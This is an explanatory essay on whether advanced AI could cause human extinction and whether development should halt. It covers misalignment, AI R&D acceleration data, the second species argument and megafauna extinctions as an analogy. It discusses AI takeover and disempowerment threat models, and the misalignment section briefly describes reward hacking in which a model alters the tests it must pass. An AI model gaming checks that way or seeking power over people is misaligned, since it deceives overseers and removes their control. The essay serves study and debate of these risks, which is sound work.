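# Whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and what that implies for halting its development

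## What is being claimed: extinction, loss of control and a halt to AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. Many AI researchers take this possibility seriously, including some who invented the methods behind today's systems. Some of them conclude that companies should stop building more capable AI, and that governments should force them to stop if they refuse.

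In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies build advanced AI. The statement did not commit them to stopping any of that work. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that went further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.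 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into effect in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

The dispute is over whether AI more intelligent than people would cause human extinction and whether its development should stop. These are separate questions. Someone might expect extinction but still oppose a halt because they think no government could enforce one. Someone else might want a halt because they fear mass unemployment, without considering extinction.

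### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophes with survivors

Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment is a lasting state in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

Suppose AI systems run the farms, the courts and the armies. They keep everybody fed and healthy, and no vote, strike or revolt can change how they run things. Nobody has died, but people have permanently lost their say over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome in its own right, even where people live in comfort. They also point out that it could begin without a disaster, with institutions handing over one decision after another until they had no realistic way of taking them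 back. Even after handing over decisions, people keep control as long as they can still overrule or replace the system.

Suppose someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills nine people in ten. That would be the worst event in human history, but it would leave more than 800 million people alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. The catastrophe would not be existential if their descendants rebuilt, but it would be if something kept them from ever rebuilding, even though the species survived. If the pathogen killed everyone, humanity would be extinct without having lost control to a machine, because the AI did what its user asked.

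These distinctions matter because extinction is much harder to bring about than disaster. People live in many places under very different conditions, and some can adapt to almost anything. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They think humanity would probably survive many of the dangers of advanced AI, including economic upheaval, war, AI-assisted terrorism and police states. The exception, in their view, is AI capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. Such an AI might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. On this account, extinction would result from disempowerment, so evidence that AI could take control is not enough to show that everyone would die.

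### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than the best humans at all cognitive tasks, including science, planning, persuasion, mathematics and programming. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

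The fear that superintelligence could soon follow AGI rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI and each advance speeds up the next. A company might use its best model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, then use those methods to train a new model that is a better researcher. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Scher and colleagues think this process could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. To prevent superintelligence, their treaty would therefore stop development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research.

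Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It arises because developers don't write a model's behavior line by line. Instead, an automated training process adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, until its outputs score well. As Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it will behave in situations unlike its training. A small-scale example is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. For example, a model asked to write code that passes a set of tests may alter the tests.

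None of this requires malice. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question, since a system could seek more resources or freedom of action simply because they help it do its task. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI need not seek power.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The argument concerns superintelligent machines, which do not yet exist. But AI can already do long stretches of skilled work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the best models manage tasks that take a skilled person several working days. The horizon doubles about every 3.6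 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). AI is also speeding up its own development. On November 10 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people rather than how long the AI works. To estimate it, METR times people doing the tasks, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The estimates are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. Changing the mix of tasks was enough to shorten the measured doubling time since 2023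 from 165 days to 131. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the trend was steeply upward under both sets of tasks.

The more serious doubt is that models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on these kinds of tasks too. Faisal reports that METR rated the newest Claude Opus model "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

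The investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on the work that AI companies' employees give to their models. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam found time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart at the same success rate were 41 and 33 times longer. The gap matters for recursive self-improvement because choosing what to research takes judgment, and nobody can check the choice quickly.

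Even so, there is evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold as a doubling of the baseline pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. The company based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

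METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar conclusion after examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from this to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, though he calls the extrapolation naive. Other researchers will find METR's estimate hard to test because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

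### What a halt would stop

A halt is any deliberate stop to building more capable AI. A pause is a halt with an end date or an end condition, such as proof of safety. A ban is a halt with no end, which governments enforce by law or treaty. A slowdown is weaker than a halt because developers keep building more capable AI but take longer to do it, perhaps by testing each model for months before starting the next.

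The signers of the 2025 statement used the word "prohibition", but by these definitions they asked for a pause, because they named the conditions under which it should end. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is also a pause, though they accept that it might last for decades. A pause provides time for something, usually research into making AI pursue what people intend, whereas a ban makes sense to someone who thinks that no such research could ever justify the risk, or who does not want superintelligence even if it is safe.

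Proposals also differ in which activities they would stop: research on new methods, training models, or putting those models to use. Stopping only public releases would do little about recursive self-improvement, since a company can keep a model in-house and use it for its own research. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in use and cap training instead. Their treaty would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The cap is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as much computation. Because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, the treaty would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence.

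A company can halt its own work, and a country can halt the companies on its territory. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition of nearly every state, because those who stop alone leave AI development to those who continue. AI companies make a similar point about themselves. In Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's October prospectus ties any deliberate pacing of development to industry-wide action. In the prospectus, Anthropic also presents recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it.

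### The argument, step by step

Put together, the case for a halt on grounds of extinction runs as follows.

1. AI will surpass people at all cognitive tasks.
2. Greater intelligence gives control, as it gave people control over the fate of gorillas.
3. An AI with that much control would act against human interests.
4. The result would be human extinction.
5. The probability of this is high enough to justify drastic measures; many experts put it at around 10 percent.
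6. A halt would lower that probability.

Therefore, AI development should halt.

The first five steps are about the risk and the sixth is about the policy. The argument can fail at any of them, and evidence for one step is not necessarily evidence for the next. For example, evidence that models are catching up with people in software engineering supports the first step but not the third.

The first four steps also determine the probability in the fifth. The chance of extinction by this route is the chance that the first step holds, times the chance that the second holds given the first, and so on through the fourth. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 percent chance gets about 41 percent, while someone who gives each 30 percent gets less than 1 percent. Modest disagreements about the steps can therefore produce a much larger one about the conclusion. This product is only part of the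 risk from AI because it doesn't include other routes to extinction, such as a person using AI to make a weapon.

The fifth step contains a value judgment as well as an estimate, because people who agree on a probability may disagree about what response it justifies. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

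If a step in the argument is wrong, the implications depend on which step it is. If the first is wrong only about timing, the danger is postponed. If the fourth is wrong and people would survive under the rule of machines, they would still be permanently disempowered, which many would think enough to justify a halt. The bleakest case is that the sixth is wrong, because the danger would then be real and a halt would not remedy it.

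## The argument that greater intelligence gives control

The second step in the case for a halt, that greater intelligence gives control, rests mostly on an analogy with other animals. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet people decide where gorillas can live and whether anyone may hunt them. The usual explanation is that people are cleverer. If that is right, machines cleverer than people might make similar decisions about us.

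This is the second species argument. Its standard form comes from *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. It has three premises, slightly condensed below.

1. Humans control other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, humans will lose control over the future.
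3. AI will be that species.

Therefore, humans will lose control to AI.

"Species" is a loose word here, since AI isn't alive. The argument requires only a new group of agents that surpass people at whatever gave people control. The third premise, that AI will surpass people at all cognitive tasks, is also the first step in the case for a halt. The remaining questions are whether cognitive ability explains human control and whether it would also give AI control.

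### Versions of the conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and said we should expect them to take control at some stage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts this in *If We Succeed* (2022).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made a more modest argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and argued that our fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. Such dependence need not be bad, as when a patient's fate depends on a surgeon. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Bostrom directed, was also cautious about control in its notice for the book, which described such a machine as "possibly beyond our control".

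The "gorilla problem", which Russell named in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), is whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. In the 2022 essay, Russell reasons that intelligence gives us power over other species, that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that we will then have to retain power forever over things more powerful than we are. Russell's proposed solution is to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

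The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave the argument its name and added the condition that AIs don't want to obey us. In that case, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. Ngo broke this into four claims: people will build superintelligent AIs, those AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, the goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo was most confident of the first claim and next most confident of the last, assuming that the other three hold. Ngo thus considered the step from superior ability to control fairly secure once AIs were working against us, but thought the outcome would still depend on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what it is doing, how tightly they constrain it, and how well they cooperate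 with one another.

The most recent versions are the least hedged. AI Impacts adds to the second premise the claim that the future will lose most of its value. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, conclude their summary by saying that AI will dominate humans, though they list objections straight afterward. Over ten years, the conclusion drawn from the same fact about people and animals changed from dependence to domination. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, likes the argument but is more cautious, calling it "very far from airtight" and using it to prompt intuitions.

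### How intelligence became control

Intelligence gave people control indirectly, through a series of other abilities, each of which made the next more useful.

Planning is the most basic way intelligence gives control. A hunter who can predict where a deer will go can dig a pit there in advance. Planning also works against rivals. In a 2015 talk that AI Impacts quotes, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals had never flicked humanity's off switch, though they had reason to. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this than we are.

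Tools supply the force that the body lacks. With a spear, a person can kill an animal that would win a fight at close quarters. Language lets a whole group follow one person's plan, and lets someone who has never seen a flood learn what to do in one. Because people can teach, each generation starts with what the previous one knew, and after enough generations people collectively know far more than anyone could work out in a lifetime. Laws, money and writing let millions of strangers work together on projects that none of them could carry out alone or even fully understand.

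People can take over gorillas' habitat without fighting or even disliking them, so the gorillas' strength hardly matters. For example, a ministry might sell the logging rights to a forest where gorillas live. A company then cuts a road, and farmers follow it and plant maize where the gorillas used to feed. AI Impacts points out that when people and other animals want the same land, people tend to get their way.

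Russell defines power as being able to achieve your objectives whatever anyone else wants or does. AI could have this power without a body, as long as it had money, access to computers, and people or machines to carry out its instructions. People might willingly give it these. Grace and Young compare us to Henry VI of England, who became king as a baby. A child king holds the office, but his advisers make the decisions because they understand how to govern. But Grace and Young also note that people already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks without losing control to it. A driver who lets a navigation app pick the route still picks the destination, whereas the king's advisers could choose the kingdom's goals as well as how to pursue them.

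### Was it intelligence?

Cleverer animals do not control less clever ones, though they would if intelligence generally gave control. Grace and Young point out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it is hard to see any sense in which elephants have dominated them. Insects are not very intelligent, but AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024) notes that they are everywhere.

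This doesn't refute the first premise. Perhaps intelligence brings control only above some threshold, such as the ability to pass on complicated skills, and only humans have crossed it. But then the evidence for the premise comes from a single species, which makes it hard to separate intelligence from everything else unusual about humans, such as speech, skillful hands and a willingness to cooperate with strangers. Ngo adds a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" and thinks our intelligence would have got us nowhere without it. An AI might be intelligent but lack that drive.

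The argument also depends on which abilities count. Calculators are better than everyone at arithmetic but control no one. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), treats the calculator objection as barely worth answering, but responds more fully to a related one from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet this does not protect chimpanzees from humans.

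That is a good answer to Kelly, but it also shows that a species can lead in an important mental ability and still be at another's mercy, because control depends on having the right abilities. Ngo's version deals with this by referring to the types of tasks through which people gain and keep control. This makes the premise close to true by definition, since anyone who beats us at all of those tasks could presumably take control from us. The uncertainty is now about which tasks those are. If they include winning elections, being trusted with an army or owning land, being cleverer may not be enough.

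### Culture and numbers

Human history poses a harder problem for the first premise, because if intelligence alone gives control, it did so very slowly for humans. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and farming is about 12,000 years old. For most of the time before farming, people who were probably as clever as we are lived in small groups and had little control over their surroundings, although they may have helped to wipe out many large mammals.

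Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, an imaginary genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace attributes Bob's advantage to what earlier people discovered and to living among millions of others who trade, specialize and communicate. Without these, Grace argues, human-level intelligence gets you almost nothing, just a "piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

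The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for this view of human success in *The Secret of Our Success*. He gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in country where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, without preparing it as the Yandruwandha did to make it safe. The one member of their party who survived did so because the Yandruwandha took him in. Though intelligent, the explorers couldn't work out in time what other people had learned over many generations.

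Even within one society, greater intelligence gives people less power than one might expect. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of control over the world. Large achievements take many people. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand for several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, worked on it. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. People who expect this are confusing what a human can do with what a human society can do.

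If humans are all very similar in intelligence, differences in IQ may not tell us anything about superintelligence. Grace doubts that they are so similar and points to chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst. By some guesses, that is as wide as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random. But chess is a poor test of this, because a grandmaster's lead owes a great deal to study, and therefore to culture. The comparison between Alice and Bob also can't show that intelligence is unimportant, because it holds intelligence roughly constant. No amount of schooling would give a chimpanzee Bob's life. The history supports the view that humans needed both a useful culture and brains capable of learning from it to gain control.

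### Whether AI could have a culture too

Developers train AI models on an enormous amount of what people have written down, so a new model, unlike Alice, starts with much of the knowledge Bob inherited. It may then make better use of that knowledge than Bob can. A surgeon takes decades to train, and that expertise is lost when the surgeon dies. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. If the company later improves the model, it can replace all the copies at once.

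AI Impacts therefore lists speed, numbers, ease of copying and coordination as possible advantages of AI, separate from the quality of its thinking. Russell expects every general-purpose AI to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and recursive improvement among many AIs to be important in getting from human-level AI to superintelligence. Grace, who raised the culture objection, agrees with much of this, and her best guess is that AI systems will easily surpass people at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating. That could put them in an even stronger position than their individual intelligence alone would.

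The objection from culture raises the level of capability that AI would need to take control, but it doesn't defeat the argument. A single machine somewhat cleverer than Einstein would be no match for a civilization, but a very large number of such machines working together might be. Grace thinks that AI systems which together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems which amounted to a million human civilizations probably could. Where the danger starts between those two is an empirical question. METR's time horizons aren't enough to settle it, because the total work AI does also depends on how many copies are running and what they are working on.

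Some of what people know is also hard to copy. A factory's owner benefits from the knowledge its engineers built into it without having to understand it, but nobody can get the same benefit by reading about factories on the internet. More importantly, Bob's power depends on his place in society. He can earn wages, own a house, sign contracts and vote. AI systems can't do these things unless people let them, and Grace expects that many of them will work for human owners who keep the proceeds, so even a highly skilled AI may accumulate no wealth of its own.

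The argument also depends on the assumption that AIs would cooperate with each other. A thousand copies of a model working for rival companies may do what their employers want and compete as hard as human staff would. If the copies were good at coordinating, they could make a joint bid for power, but whether they had a reason to would depend on their goals.

People will also have better tools. Grace observes that an AI system that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who used AI. If people can always direct AI tools nearly as capable as any independent AI, the independent AI's advantage over them may stay small. This is most plausible for big, slow decisions, when there is time to consult a tool, and least plausible in a fast-moving conflict.

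These obstacles are real, but most exist by choice, and companies have commercial reasons to remove them. An AI that can spend money and run other machines is more useful than one that has to ask first. Grace's argument also concerns only systems somewhat more capable than the best humans. It gives reasons to expect such systems to gain power slowly, and Grace allows that more powerful ones might take control later. A slow gain in power would give people time to notice the problem and act, but it would not guarantee that they kept control indefinitely.

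### Corporations and colonies

The second premise has a different weakness. People already live among things more capable than any individual. A car company, for example, can design and manufacture a million cars a year, which no single person could do. Companies also try to gain power, and they pursue profit, which only partly overlaps with human welfare. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the usual case for existential risk from AI and finds that the argument works about as well. Corporations cause plenty of trouble, but hardly anyone expects them to end humanity. Since the same argument would prove something false about corporations, it must be missing a premise.

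Grace suggests that corporations may be safe because they consist of people, who can control them, or because they are not smart enough or don't pursue their goals consistently enough. If so, Grace says, the argument has to include these reasons and show that they don't apply to AI.

Advanced AI plausibly differs from corporations in ways that matter for control. A corporation can't do anything unless its employees do it, and they can refuse, resign or call the police. It is also no better than its best people at any single piece of thinking, since people do all the thinking. A company whose managers, engineers and guards were all AI systems would have neither limitation. The need for people has kept corporations in check, so their example is weak evidence that a capable organization without that need would be harmless. It suggests a better version of the second premise, that humans will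 lose control to something that surpasses them and no longer needs their cooperation.

The history of states fits this version. Grace and Young object that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually became independent. This is a fair objection to the view that superior capability leads straight to extinction, but a weaker one to the claim about control, because the colonized countries did lose control, often for generations. To regain it, India's independence movement put pressure on Britain by withdrawing the cooperation of the Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers Britain relied on to rule. In Australia and North America, settlers wanted the land more than the labor, and they kept most of the land. Unlike gorillas, people would have some cooperation to withdraw for as long as AI depended on them to build its chips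 and keep the power on.

How much extra intelligence would help also depends on how much room a task leaves for improvement. Nobody, however clever, can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. Grace suspects that forks are already about as good as they can be, and that AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than we do, because the weather is chaotic. If running the world were mostly like these tasks, a superintelligence would have little advantage over well-equipped humans. But in a struggle for control, a side only has to be better than its opponent, and Grace guesses that there is a lot of room above human ability overall.

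The most important difference between our position and the gorillas' is that we would be the ones making AI. Russell acknowledges in Edge's *Defining Intelligence* that the analogy is inexact because gorillas never consciously designed us. Bostrom counts it as our one advantage that "we get to make the first move". People can decide what to build and when, test it before using it, and try to give it goals they like. If they succeed, its greater ability will serve them, and the second premise will fail however intelligent the machine is. If they can't reliably choose its goals, having made it will help them little. We can't tell from the gorilla argument which outcome to expect, because it has no premise about what goals AI would have.

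The argument also contains no premise about death. In Bostrom's version humans end up dependent on a machine, and in Ngo's they lose the ability to shape a worthwhile future, but they could be alive in both. Gorillas, for example, are disempowered but not extinct. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and conservationists have since brought their numbers up to around 1,000, according to the website Information Matters. The gorillas had no say in their rescue or in the hunting and farming that nearly wiped them out.

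## What happened to large mammals, and what it shows

Most of the largest land mammals that people once lived alongside are extinct. Fifty thousand years ago, elephants or their relatives lived on every continent except Australia and Antarctica. South America had ground sloths as heavy as elephants, and Australia had a relative of the wombat that weighed more than a tonne. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 species of plant-eating land mammals from this period that weighed at least a tonne on average. Eleven survive: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, two wild relatives of cattle, the hippopotamus and the giraffe.

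If people killed off the other 46, the history of large mammals is the best record we have of what happens to other species when a more capable one arrives. The second species argument concludes only that people would lose control. This history also bears on whether people would die and what might save them.

### Where and when the animals died out

Biologists usually call animals above about 45 kg megafauna. In a 2004 paper in *Science*, the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues counted the losses of large mammals by genus, a group of closely related species. Africa lost about a fifth of its genera, Eurasia just over a third, North America nearly three-quarters, South America more than four-fifths and Australia nearly nine-tenths.

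Counts of species show the same contrast between Africa and the Americas. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) lists 177 species of mammals weighing at least 10 kg that disappeared from the world or from a whole continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. South America lost 62 of them, North America 43 and Africa 18. No country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 percent of its large mammal species, whereas Uruguay lost 78 percent.

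The losses came at different times in different places. In Australia and New Guinea, most happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. People may have reached Australia as early as 65,000 years ago, and nearly 90 percent of its land species over 44 kg had disappeared by about 46,000 years ago, according to *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny*. In the Americas, the losses began between 20,000 and 15,000 years ago and continued for about 10,000 years. Madagascar lost its giant animals about 1,000 years ago. New Zealand lost the moas, its giant flightless birds, about 600 years ago, soon after Polynesians settled there. Svenning and colleagues report that in places where no earlier human species had lived, well-dated extinctions always fall around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

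Small mammals mostly survived. Leaving out species found only on islands, Svenning and colleagues count 27 extinctions among 3,705 species of land mammals under 1 kg, or less than 1 percent. The share rises to 32 percent between 45 and 100 kg, which includes most adult humans. It reaches 55 percent between 100 and 500 kg and 83 percent above a tonne.

Large animals attract hunters because a single kill provides a lot of food. They also breed slowly. An elephant is pregnant for nearly two years, usually has one calf, and takes about a decade to mature. A species like this does well as long as its adults rarely die, but it can't replace them quickly if more of them start dying.

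Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (2026), in *Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, studied 396 species of African ungulates, a group in which they include elephants, over 23 million years. Larger species went extinct at lower rates than smaller ones, probably because they ranged widely and could cope with local shortages. If hunting caused the later extinctions, being large became dangerous after millions of years of being safe, once hunters could regularly kill healthy adults. Humanity's long survival is similarly weak evidence that it would survive a threat it has never faced.

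### A herd that nobody meant to wipe out

Suppose a herd has 10,000 slow-breeding animals, and births would normally exceed deaths by 3 percent a year. Hunters then kill an extra 5 percent of the herd each year, so deaths exceed births by 2 percent. After *t* years, the herd has 10,000 × e^(−0.02*t*) animals. It falls below two, the minimum for breeding, when *t* reaches ln(5,000) ÷ 0.02, or about 426 years.

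In the first year the herd shrinks by about 200 animals, too few for anyone to notice without counting. It halves every 35 years. An old hunter might remember bigger herds, but young hunters would think the herds they grew up with were normal. Hunters can wipe out the herd without wanting to or even knowing that it is disappearing. A deer population that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year could lose the same 5 percent to hunters and keep growing.

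Real herds don't shrink at a constant rate. As a herd gets smaller, each animal has more to eat and may breed faster, and hunters may stop looking for prey that has become rare. Either change could save the herd. But hunters who live mainly on deer can still kill every mammoth they happen to meet, and a very small herd can die out through inbreeding or a bad winter.

The time to extinction also depends heavily on the rate of decline. If the herd shrank by only 0.2 percent a year, it would last about 4,260 years. People could therefore have caused an extinction even where they lived alongside the animals for millennia. Svenning and colleagues reject the "blitzkrieg" theory, in which hunters swept through a continent and killed off its large mammals almost at once, because people and some of the extinct species overlapped for thousands of years. They think slow attrition fits the evidence much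 better.

By the same calculation, if the human population of 8 billion shrank by 2 percent a year, it would take about 1,100 years to fall below two. People, however, keep records of births and deaths, so they would immediately notice the first year's loss of 160 million. A slow decline could wipe them out only if they were unable to stop it, which means they would already have lost control.

### Hunters or climate

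Climate change is the main rival explanation. The last ice age was at its coldest about 21,000 years ago and ended about 11,700 years ago. As the ice retreated, forest or wetland replaced grassland in some places, so animals that needed open grassland might have starved even without hunting. Many of the American extinctions happened around this time, but people were also spreading through the Americas, so it is hard to separate the two causes by date.

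Sandom and colleagues instead compared 229 regions covering most of the world to test two predictions. If climate was responsible, losses should be worst where temperature and rainfall changed most. If people were responsible, losses should be worst where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and mildest in sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved. Human history alone explained 64 percent of the variation between regions, and climate alone explained 20 percent. Adding climate to human history improved the fit only slightly. South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar changes in climate, yet South America lost far more species. Eurasia was the only place where losses were greater in regions with larger temperature changes.

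These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers sorted human history into three categories that nearly match groups of continents, so the 229 regions amount to a handful of independent cases. The human effect remained when they corrected for the similarity of neighboring regions, but no correction can rule out that some other difference between Africa and the Americas explains the result.

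Earlier ice ages provide separate evidence. Severe ice ages have occurred about every 100,000 years for roughly the last million years, and Svenning and colleagues point out that several were at least as harsh as the last one. None of the earlier ones wiped out large animals in particular. Elephants and their relatives lived in North America for 16 million years, through repeated large changes in climate, and disappeared only after people arrived.

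Fungal spores in lake mud help date the decline of large plant-eaters. Some fungi grow on these animals' dung, so a drop in their spores suggests that there were fewer animals. In eastern North America, the spores declined before the Younger Dryas, a sudden return of cold that some researchers blame for the extinctions. In Australia, they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much.

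Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, studied 139 large species that survived. An animal has two copies of its genome, and the pattern of differences between them can be used to estimate how large its ancestral population was at different times. The researchers fitted a model of population size to the climate between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict later population sizes. Its predictions got steadily worse toward the present because it did not predict a huge decline over the last 50,000 years. The best-fitting model used the dates of human arrival and no climate data. These genetic estimates are rough, since a population that splits into separate groups can look like one that changes size, but they don't depend on finding fossils.

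Even so, there is no consensus. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, found that 82 attributed the extinctions mainly to people, 82 mainly to climate and 71 to both. Most of the rest named no main cause. In ecology journals, human explanations were about twice as common as climatic ones. In journals of Quaternary science, which covers the ice ages, it was the other way around, and most archaeology papers didn't choose. This tally can't settle the matter, because it gives a study of one lake as much weight as a study of the world, but it suggests that researchers' conclusions depend partly on their training. The review disputes that the debate is nearly over. It also reports objections that global studies rely on poor data, noting that about a third of Australia's extinct species have no dates.

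Archaeologists have also asked why there are so few sites where people clearly killed these animals. Australia and New Guinea have none so far. A cut on a giant kangaroo's leg bone looked like evidence of hunting, but *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that someone probably made it after the bone had dried out or fossilized, perhaps while collecting fossils. In North America, stone tools often lie beside mammoth bones, but people may have been scavenging animals that were already dead, according to a study reported in July in Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026). Earlier the same month, Ben Potter and colleagues argued that the first Americans specialized in hunting mammoths and giant ground sloths. The team found spears and butchery tools but nothing suited to trapping small animals, according to Popular Archeology's *Early hunter-gatherers in the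 Americas likely targeted large prey such as mammoths*. Those who blame hunters reply that very few carcasses fossilize, so we shouldn't expect many kill sites.

Recent reviews therefore disagree. Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the dominant cause and climate was not a substantial one, while the systematic review treats the question as open for Australia and the Americas. Researchers broadly agree that people played a central part on islands such as New Zealand and Madagascar. The evidence favors people as a major cause on the continents too, mainly because climate explanations do not easily account for the animals' survival through earlier ice ages, but the share of continental losses people caused is much less clear. The island extinctions are enough to establish that a more capable species can wipe out others without planning to, but estimates of how often to expect this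 depend more on the continental evidence.

### What saved the survivors

Among the large species that survived, Bergman and colleagues found population declines in 91 percent of those they studied. They estimate that the total number of large wild animals fell by 92 to 95 percent over 50,000 years. But some factors did improve a species' chances of surviving.

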